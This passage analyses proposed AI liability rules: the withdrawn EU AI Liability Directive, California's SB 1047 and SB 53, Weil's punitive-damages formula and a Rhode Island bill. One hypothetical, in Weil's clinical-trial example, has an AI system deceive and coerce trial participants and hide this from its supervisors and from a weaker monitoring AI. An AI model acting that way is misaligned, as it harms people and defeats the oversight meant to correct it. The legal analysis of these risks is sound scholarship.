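The company could rebut either presumption. "High-risk" had the same meaning as in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI systems. For high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act duties counted as fault, such as the duties to use suitable training data and to let a person supervise the system.

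### The 2024 assessment

Several governments and members of the European Parliament doubted that Europe needed this directive as well as the product rules, so the Parliament's legal affairs committee asked for a second assessment to supplement the Commission's own. The Parliament's research service published it on 19 September 2024. Philipp Hacker, who wrote it, had already called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" in the subtitle of his 2022 paper, *The European AI Liability Directives*.

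Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had considered too few options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. The missing options included a directly applicable regulation, strict liability with caps, and a full reversal of the burden of proof, according to Linklaters' law firm summary, *Tackling AI liability*. Leaving out caps was a serious gap because the Parliament's 2020 draft included them and a limit on payouts makes a risk easier to insure.

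Hacker thought strict liability would simplify compensation and make companies bear the costs they cause, but might discourage small firms, invite vexatious lawsuits over immaterial harm and keep some beneficial systems off the market. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* criticizes him for listing these interests without showing how to balance them.

He did propose different rules for different systems. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and fines violators, but the fines don't compensate anyone. For banned systems he recommended either strict liability or presumptions of fault and causation that the company could not rebut. Strict liability is easiest to accept here, since there is no harm in discouraging an activity that is already illegal. Noerr's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), another law firm summary, reports that he also wanted legislators to consider strict liability for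 certain other systems.

Hacker thought the AI Act's high-risk list reflected dangers to society more than dangers to individuals. He therefore suggested a wider "high-impact" category that would add general-purpose models, autonomous vehicles and more kinds of insurance software. According to LexBlog, the category would also cover transport applications more generally.

General-purpose models would have been subject to fault-based liability with presumptions. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, document certain matters and reduce large-scale, or "systemic", risks. If a developer skipped the evaluation and its model then harmed someone, a court would presume that the omission led to the harmful output. That would make it easier to prove causation against developers who test too little, a problem Weil raised. MediaLaws objects that developers cannot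 foresee every use of such a model, so they would need a detailed code of practice to know what the duty to reduce risks requires.

Several of Hacker's smaller changes would also have helped victims. Anyone who was not a competitor could have obtained evidence by showing only that damage had occurred and that an AI system was involved. The company would have had to present the evidence in terms a non-expert could follow, and it could not have defended itself just by pointing out that all machine learning makes mistakes. The companies in a supply chain might have been presumed to share liability equally among themselves.

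He also recommended turning the directive into a regulation covering all software. Linklaters called the ideas of strict liability and a regulation "extremely far-reaching and controversial". Governments that already disliked the original, more modest directive were unlikely to accept these changes.

### The withdrawal

According to press reports that MediaLaws cites, France, Italy and Denmark repeated their objections at a meeting of national officials in November 2024. These ranged from complaints about the text's complexity for victims to calls for the Commission to withdraw it. Hungary, which chaired the talks, had circulated changes that would have made the presumption easier to use. Poland took over as chair in January 2025 and wanted to continue the talks.

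On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw, because it saw no agreement on a final text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, added in April that the Commission had proposed many digital rules in recent years and needed to simplify them before presenting more.

Axel Voss, who again led the legal affairs committee's work on the directive, wanted to continue. *AI liability directive*, an official European Parliament history of the proposal, gives a timetable with his draft report due in June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. But the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and urged Voss's committee to reject it. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025.

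The institutions had not agreed on the directive, but they had barely tried to. The Parliament had suspended its work until the AI Act passed in 2024, and the Commission gave up on it before the Parliament's committees or the member governments had produced a text to vote on.

### What Bertolini thought was wrong with it

The Parliament published the second study on 24 July 2025, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) defended strict liability for high-risk systems, as he had in a 2020 study for the same committee. He is a professor of private law, and the study presents his own views, not an official position of the Parliament.

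Bertolini describes European policy as a "great reversal". In 2017 the Parliament wanted binding liability rules for robots, with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and was willing to leave most other matters to voluntary codes. By 2025 the EU had detailed binding safety rules and had put off a common liability regime. Bertolini finds it contradictory to drop liability rules to spare companies a burden, because liability costs them money only after harm occurs. This is overstated, since his own scheme relies on companies buying insurance, which they pay for whether or not anyone gets hurt.

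His criticism of the presumption of causation is stronger. In his example, a car with a self-driving mode leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. A component may have failed, or the driver may have switched the system off or ignored a warning to take over. To use the presumption, the owner of the parked vehicle must first show that the AI system's output caused the damage. If courts require proof that the software, not the driver, steered the car off the road, the owner must prove the hardest part of the case before the presumption applies. If courts treat the whole car as the AI system, this step becomes easy, and Bertolini says the result would closely resemble strict liability. But the owner would still have to prove a breach of duty, so the resemblance is weaker than he suggests.

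For high-risk systems, the presumption would have applied only to breaches of AI Act duties, so it would not have covered a driver who crashed by breaking an ordinary traffic rule. Malpractice law usually examines everything a doctor did, but the directive would have focused on whether the doctor followed the AI system's instructions for use. Bertolini expected courts to avoid such results by ignoring the directive and applying national strict liability rules, where they had them.

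He compared four options and ranked them as follows.

| Rank | Option | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict liability for high-risk systems | The most uniform rule, with the least to dispute in court |
| 2 | Presumed fault for high-risk systems | A clear, self-contained rule, though companies can still clear themselves |
| 3 | Withdrawal | National laws drift apart |
| 4 | The 2022 directive unchanged | National laws drift apart anyway, and a directive already in force blocks a better one |

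So one of the directive's most persistent critics from the strict liability side thought that withdrawing it was better than passing it.

### One operator who pays

Bertolini's preferred rule keeps the core of the Parliament's 2020 draft, under which the operator of a high-risk system pays for the harm the system causes, however careful the operator was. Unlike that draft, his rule does not cap compensation, uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, and makes a single operator liable to the victim.

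That operator is the business that controls the system and benefits from it, and is usually the last business in contact with the victim. The 2020 draft had made all operators jointly liable, and Bertolini explains his objection with another accident. A man with a bionic arm dies when his car leaves the road. He may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, a technician may have serviced it poorly, or he may have missed a service appointment. Joint liability works when several parties are responsible and only their shares are in doubt. Here nobody knows whether the arm's manufacturer or the maintenance firm contributed to the accident at all.

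Bertolini objects to making every operator liable simply for being one, because each would then insure against the whole risk and customers would pay for the same cover several times. The objection is fair, although companies that already work together could agree to share one policy. Bertolini also weakens it by suggesting that joint liability might still be worth adding to protect victims.

To match the AI Act, he would make both the provider and the deployer liable, each for its own activity. Someone hurt while using a branded product would claim against the provider, and someone hurt by a system that a business was using would claim against that business. This leaves out an important group of bystanders, because the AI Act does not count a person who uses AI privately as a deployer. For example, if a privately owned self-driving car hits a pedestrian, neither the pedestrian nor a business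 was using the car. Legislators would have to make the provider liable in such cases or leave them to national traffic law.

The operator would have a defence of force majeure, and Bertolini is open to a second defence where the victim behaved with total recklessness. He rejects caps on compensation because a limit of 2 million euros is more than the damage a smart-home device is likely to cause and far too little for a driverless car crash with several victims. The victim could also claim for damage to the AI system itself, which the Product Liability Directive excludes.

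After paying victims, the operator could recover the money from whoever caused the malfunction, under its contracts or under product liability law. A business facing many similar claims can look for a pattern and bring one large case, whereas each victim might find a lawsuit too expensive for the sum at stake.

Bertolini cares much less than Shavell about making companies careful. He thinks reputation and safety regulation do that better than liability. He wants strict liability mainly so that victims are compensated and companies spread the cost through insurance and prices. But people also buy less when prices rise, so his scheme would still produce the lower activity level that Shavell wanted.

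### Whether his rule is simpler and cheaper

Bertolini argues that strict liability would make most litigation unnecessary. It would certainly leave victims with less to prove. They would not have to identify a breach of duty, connect it to the system's output or fight for the company's internal documents.

The problem with the self-driving car, however, would remain under his own rule. The operator pays for harm caused by a process "driven by" the AI system. If the human driver had switched the system off, it is hard to say that the AI drove anything, so a court would again have to find out who was steering. Diagnoses that a doctor and an AI system reach together would raise a similar problem. The rule is much simpler to apply to machines that act alone, such as cleaning robots and drones, than to those that share a task with a person.

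Companies would also have more reason to dispute whether a system is high-risk. Bertolini admits that the AI Act leaves this uncertain and lets providers document their own view that a system falls outside the category. Two industrial robots might use similar AI to avoid obstacles, yet only one might count as high-risk because it needs outside certification. He proposes that a public authority settle the classification in advance, which would simplify court cases but require more administration.

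Some of the difficulty of proof would move to a second lawsuit, because an operator that wants to recover its money from a manufacturer under product liability law must still address whether the product was defective. Although this is a burden, it is probably an improvement, because the operator is better placed to do this than an injured stranger and can decide that the case isn't worth bringing.

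The total legal bill also depends on how many people claim, so a cheaper procedure for each victim need not reduce it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI systems injure 100 people. Under fault with presumptions, 20 of them sue, and each case costs 50,000 euros in legal fees, or 1 million altogether. If strict liability cut the cost to 10,000 euros per case but all 100 people claimed, the total would still be 1 million. Many more victims would be compensated, and companies would certainly pay more in compensation.

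Bertolini's second choice is presumed fault, under which the operator would be liable unless it proved that it had met specific duties under the AI Act. He says this would achieve "almost comparable results". He acknowledges that Gerhard Wagner, who criticised the 2020 draft, disagrees with him about how simple strict liability is.

The case for strict liability over presumed fault therefore depends less on cost than on accidents in which the company did everything right, since it would be liable for them under strict liability but not under presumed fault.

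### After the withdrawal

The Commission announced the withdrawal without offering a replacement, so injured people in the EU must rely on the product liability rules and national law.

Bertolini predicted that countries would each make their own rules and that companies would have more rules to follow. He pointed to Germany, which changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas, to an AI bill then under discussion in Italy, and to the many national laws on drone accidents. These examples only partly support him, because they all predate the withdrawal and so show that liability already differed between countries while the directive was still under consideration. His own rule would also leave some differences, since national law would still decide which kinds of harm a victim can claim for.

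### The drone accident

Bertolini's rule would help the pedestrian only if the AI system that steers the drone counts as high-risk. If it does, the delivery company, as the deployer, owes the full 400,000 euros. The pedestrian has to prove the injuries and that the drone caused them while the AI system was flying it, and nobody disputes these facts.

| Rule | Compensation when nobody can show carelessness or a defect |
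|---|---|
| The withdrawn directive | Nothing, unless a company disobeys a disclosure order and cannot rebut the presumptions |
| Bertolini's second choice, presumed fault | Nothing if the company proves that it met its duties, otherwise €400,000 |
| Bertolini's first choice, strict liability | €400,000 |

Unless its licence contract divided such losses, the company would probably recover nothing from the drone's manufacturer or the AI developer, because it could not show a defect either. It would have to treat the accident as a cost of doing business, which comes to 40 cents per delivery if it makes a million deliveries for every such accident.

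A gust of wind might excuse the manufacturer from liability under the Product Liability Directive, but it would not necessarily excuse the delivery company. The company would have to persuade the court that the gust was force majeure, and a drone operator should expect ordinary bad weather. The pedestrian's greater worry would be that the company is small and uninsured. Bertolini assumes that rational companies will insure themselves, but a company with few assets has little to lose by going without insurance.

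## California's SB 1047: a duty of care that was debated as strict liability

In August 2024, while the EU was still considering its AI Liability Directive, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill would not have imposed strict liability, because the state's Attorney General could have won penalties or damages only by showing that a developer had broken one of the bill's rules. Opponents nevertheless said it would make developers answer for whatever other people did with their models, which would have been a form of strict liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

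### Which models and harms it covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and the legislature amended it several times. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

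The bill's main threshold was roughly ten times the computation used for the most advanced models of the time, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill therefore concerned models that, as far as the committee knew, nobody had built yet.

Its safety duties concerned only "critical harm", which meant:

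- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
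- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and safeguards. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

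From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have required a hidden off switch in models other people had downloaded.

### From "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care

The March 2024 version was more demanding. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or came close to having, a capability that would make a catastrophe much easier to cause. The developer had to certify any such determination under penalty of perjury.

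An industry coalition called this a "catch-22", because nobody can test a model before training it. The committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination, and it expected that most could not. Those developers could still train the model if they adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

In June, the Assembly committee removed a later form of this exemption for models that developers judged safe. Every developer of a covered model then needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener's amendments of 15 August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

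The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made the bill more lenient by shifting the test from what a protocol achieved to how the developer behaved. A developer that followed the best available methods and still could not tell whether its model was dangerous might have taken reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance. But even the June wording would have penalised a developer for an inadequate protocol, not simply because an accident happened.

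### Who could sue, when and for how much

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. A violation could have led to a civil penalty if it caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or if it created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that just met the threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

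A 10 million dollar penalty is a fiftieth of the smallest amount of damage that counted as a critical harm. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages and punitive damages, for which the bill set no limit. Earlier versions mentioned damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text dropped those words and did not specify who would receive the damages. The penalties would have gone to a state enforcement fund.

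Under the final text, any violation could justify an injunction, even if nobody had been hurt, and penalties were also available. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, however, reported that the August amendments let the Attorney General seek only an injunction, and only after a catastrophe.

The bill also partly addressed the problem of developers that cannot pay. A court could hold all the companies in an affiliated group liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would prevent the state from recovering money. But the bill did not require insurance, so a developer with too few assets could still have left most of the harm uncompensated.

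### How the bill compared with negligence

Three days before the veto, Bryan Choi, a law professor, set out how a negligence claim against an AI developer would work. The table compares the elements of such a claim, as described in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), with the final text of SB 1047.

| | Negligence | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Not to create unreasonable risks for others | To take reasonable care against critical harms, plus specific duties such as audits |
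| Breach | Less care than a reasonable person would take | Less than reasonable care, or failure to perform a specific duty |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the injury, and the link is not too remote | For a penalty, the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat |
| Injury | Always required | Not required for an injunction, or for a penalty if the threat was imminent |
| Who sues | The injured person | The Attorney General |

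To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks, none of which would matter under strict liability.

The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk came closest to strict liability, because it did not mention care. A developer could have tested its model as well as anyone knew how and still have broken the rule if the tests missed a serious danger. This looks more like liability for a defective product than negligence, although a court might have decided that a risk nobody could foresee was not "unreasonable". But a developer whose model posed only a reasonable risk would have owed nothing if an unlikely disaster happened, whereas strict liability would have made it pay.

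Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. The same rule in SB 1047 would have settled this for covered models by making the release itself a violation, but it would not have made close cases, like the one in the worked example, easier to judge.

### Why opponents said developers would answer for everyone

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, warned in April that developers might be liable "for downstream uses over which they have no control". It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Y Combinator, which funds startups, organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The jail claim presumably came from the perjury clause, which the August amendments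 removed. But perjury requires a knowing lie, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been perjury.

CalChamber's worry had more basis in the bill's text. Critical harms included those a model had "materially enabled", so a developer could be liable if a terrorist used its model to cause one. The developer's duties also covered many "derivatives", such as copies that other people had combined with their own software. The developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to its customers.

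The Assembly committee supported the bill but had doubts about how it treated fine-tuned copies of a model. The original developer would remain responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the computation in the bill's main threshold. Yet OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee thought it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range of fine-tuning.

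The final wording may have accidentally removed much of this burden. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than 10 million dollars. Under a literal reading, a copy altered for less was not a derivative. A court might have corrected this, because the bill also required developers to test for the effects of later modifications.

Opponents were right that a developer might have to pay after someone else committed a crime, but only if the developer had also broken a rule. Negligence law already allows similar claims. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. He thinks a developer has a better defence when other people have retrained the model and it behaves very differently. SB 1047 would have weakened that defence for covered models by requiring developers to plan for such changes.

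Some opponents wrote about reasonable care as if it were a guarantee. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that "their models won't create harm". But a driver can take reasonable care and still have an accident, and the bill did not require developers to guarantee that their models would cause no harm. The letter's main objection, that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse", was more accurate. It is an argument against any duty of care for developers in cases of misuse, so it applies to negligence as much as to strict liability.

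### Who took which side

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment". Eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom about the bill in August, and NetChoice cited them in its letter to argue for a veto. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already written to Wiener. In his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener called innovation and public safety "complementary".

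AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision". Anthropic had asked for changes and received many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

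Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill from an early stage. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio called it practical. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 9.

### What tort law already required

The dispute led people to ask what duty a developer would owe if the bill failed. The Senate committee's list of existing law included a section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", with no exemption for AI companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters noted that "reasonable care" echoed existing law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* makes the same point and argues that SB 1047 "largely clarifies" what this duty means for developers of frontier models.

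The bill would still have let the state act before anyone was hurt, and a victim suing for negligence might have obtained the developer's test records. Choi explains that breaking a safety law, such as a traffic rule, can in some cases itself prove negligence. A victim could have tried the same argument about a violation of SB 1047, which expressly left other claims intact.

Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the bill, recalled in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) that the debate had exposed "a great deal of confusion", including his own. He concluded that lawsuits over AI were already possible, and he read SB 1047 as a negligence bill. He worried about liability anyway, because he considers its expansion in the mid-twentieth century a failure. One of his examples is medical malpractice premiums, which rose by 30 percent a year around 1980. But patients who sue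 for malpractice generally have to prove negligence, so the rise is evidence against generous liability in general rather than strict liability in particular.

### What lawyers and scholars proposed

Choi wanted courts to apply negligence law to AI developers without waiting for a statute. He suggested that courts might judge developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A developer that followed one respected school of thought would then have taken enough care, even if other experts disagreed. This would be more lenient than SB 1047, which would have let courts compare developers with one another but did not make the comparison decisive. It would also be risky, because a handful of companies build the most powerful models and would largely set their own standard.

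He objected that strict liability encourages safety research only if developers can find affordable ways to prevent harm. If they can't, he thinks it merely penalises them. Shavell's argument about activity level is a partial answer to this, because these developers can still decide not to release their models. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release should prefer strict liability.

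A Lawfare article accepted the bill's rules and penalties as reasonable but argued that AI companies should also be strictly liable for the harm they cause. It criticized SB 1047 for leaving victims to bear the losses when a developer followed every rule and still caused harm.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence law, which now rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. He would give developers a duty to take care that their models do not do anything that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. SB 1047 used a similar test for models that act on their own, but only when the result was a catastrophe.

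California legislators also considered reducing developers' liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have protected developers from civil claims if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified their model.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) did not mention liability in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. CalChamber and its allies had made almost the same argument to the Senate committee in the spring.

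He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This was only partly fair, because the duties covered every large model but concerned catastrophes. A developer did not have to guard against ordinary mistakes in a model that summarised emails.

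Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". He asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. His objection to the threshold would also apply to a strict liability law that used the same one, but the message does not show what he thought of strict liability itself.

### What survived in SB 53

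In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It has applied since January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Wiener's office. It keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but drops the enforceable duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and the Attorney General's power to claim damages for harm.

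SB 53 does not hold developers strictly liable for harm their models cause. Ramakrishnan notes that its legislative findings say safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings don't create legal duties. A developer's published protocols could still help a victim suing for negligence, who could compare what the company promised with what it did.

The misunderstanding about SB 1047 outlasted the bill. The 2025 interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* described the bill as making AI companies "liable for any harms caused by their AI models", although the legislature had settled on a standard of reasonable care a year earlier.

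### The drone accident

SB 1047 would not have helped the pedestrian. It applied to developers, so the delivery company would have had no duties under it. The developer would have had duties only if training the drone's AI system took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over 100 million dollars, which is very unlikely for software that steers a small aircraft. The injuries cost 400,000 euros, about a thousandth of the minimum damage that the bill counted as a critical harm.

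Even if the drone had run on a covered model, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty only if a violation had caused the injury, for instance because the developer had ignored its own safety protocol. The penalty clause applied to any bodily harm, so a single injury would have been enough, but in this example nobody can show that the developer was careless or broke any other rule. Any penalty would have gone to the state, and the bill would have left the pedestrian's own negligence claims unchanged.

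## Bills that make developers strictly liable: Rhode Island, New York and a model act

SB 1047 would have made developers pay only if they broke one of its rules, whereas Gabriel Weil argued that they should pay however careful they had been. His January 2024 draft paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also proposed charging developers for disasters they had risked but not caused. Ramakrishnan lists a retitled version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

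Legislators in Rhode Island and New York introduced bills in 2025 that would impose a limited kind of strict liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that covers only catastrophes.

### Why Weil considers frontier AI abnormally dangerous

Weil thinks training a frontier model meets one of the Third Restatement's two conditions because it takes so much computing power that it is clearly not in common usage. The other condition, that a high risk remains even when developers are careful, is harder to establish. Weil thinks it is met too, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer can follow every established practice and still release a model that helps terrorists build a weapon, or one that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

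A judge, not a jury, would decide whether frontier AI belongs in this category. Weil admits that adding any kind of software development would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts applying the existing rules mechanically would probably refuse. But in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he called it a relatively modest thing to ask of courts. Even if the legal step is modest, the judge would first have to accept a disputed estimate of how much danger remains when developers are careful.

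### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Strict liability on its own would do little to deter the worst disasters. A bankrupt company can't pay damages, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts. Weil told the AXRP podcast that, as he understood it, insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion.

He proposes changing the purpose of punitive damages. When an AI system causes a small accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for that risk.

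Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer losses of $100,000, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

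The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here 2 billion dollars.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, here 100,000 dollars.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause, here 10 million dollars.
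- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

If EP and EA are equal, the formula gives 20 million dollars. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. If EP is 0.2 and the average, EA, is 1, the plaintiff would get 4 million dollars. Weil includes this adjustment so that developers can't escape by fixing harmless faults and leaving the dangerous ones alone.

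The 20 million dollar figure is right only if the clinical trial accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, the expected compensable harm would be 1 million dollars, and the formula would give each participant 200 million, or 20 billion in total. The damages need to be that large because a 10 percent chance of paying 20 billion has an expected cost of 2 billion, which matches the risk.

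Weil suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would reduce the award to 2 billion, and the developer's expected payment would be only a tenth of the risk it took. But an award of 20 billion is twice what he thinks an insurance policy can cover. The rarer the small accidents are, the larger the awards must be, until the developer can't pay those either.

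Estimating N is difficult too. Weil wants the researchers who test AI models to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that a model is capable of it and the chance that the model would take it. The jury would rely on what a reasonable developer should have believed when it trained or released the model, not on what people learned later. Opposing experts would disagree, but Weil argues that developers will still face roughly the right expected cost if juries don't consistently favor one side. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a fixed formula, based on a checklist of danger signs, to limit the jury's discretion. Weil thinks many of the items are matters of degree, so jurors would still need to use judgment.

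### Objections to the punitive damages

Existing law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages of this kind. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which are considerably worse than ordinary negligence. According to Weil, no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far they can exceed compensation, and in his example they are 200 times as large.

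Weil doesn't expect courts to remove these obstacles. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil therefore prefers legislation, which could drop the malice requirement and warn companies in advance. He thinks such a warning might satisfy the due process clause.

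Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that small accidents related to catastrophes may be hard to find and that courts' estimates would vary widely. A developer might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

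A fee has the large advantage that it can be charged before anyone is hurt. But Weil's argument against taxing AI applies to it. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI systems of the same size can pose very different levels of danger. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Such a fee would do little to reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals.

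The greatest weakness in Weil's plan, which he accepts, is that it needs small accidents. If a dangerous system is likely to behave well until it causes a catastrophe, there will probably be no earlier victims who can sue. Weil points out that the plan could work without anyone ever paying damages, because developers only have to expect such lawsuits. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula is supposed to discourage this, but it can do so only if jurors can tell which precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe.

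Some developers may not believe that their systems are dangerous. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a more cautious insurer also has to be convinced that the model is safe enough to cover. A developer that could neither buy the cover nor raise enough capital to replace it could not release the model. Since insurers offer so little catastrophe cover, this requirement could stop some releases before any question of liability arose.

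### Rhode Island's bill

In early 2025 Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced S 358 and H 5224, which they presented as one measure. Weil endorsed it as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in the Rhode Island Legislative Press Bureau's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). The details below come from the House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025).

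The bill takes its thresholds from SB 1047. It covers a newly trained model if the training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. It also covers "derivatives", which include copies fine-tuned for up to $1 million. A copy fine-tuned for $5 million seems to belong to neither group, unless it qualifies as a derivative for another reason, such as being combined with other software.

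Only people who are not users of the model can sue under the bill, and only for the kind of harm that an ordinary negligence claim requires. They can't use it to sue for defamation. The bill does not define "user", so a patient who answers questions from a hospital's AI system might count as one, even though the hospital chose the system.

The developer is liable "regardless of the degree of care" it took, but only if the model did something that would have been negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult had done it. Suppose a covered model drives a car through a red light and hits a cyclist. The developer must pay even if it tested the model thoroughly. If the cyclist had instead swerved into the car's path, too late for a careful driver to stop, the developer would owe nothing. Strict liability in the narrow sense would make the developer pay in both cases, because its model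 caused both injuries.

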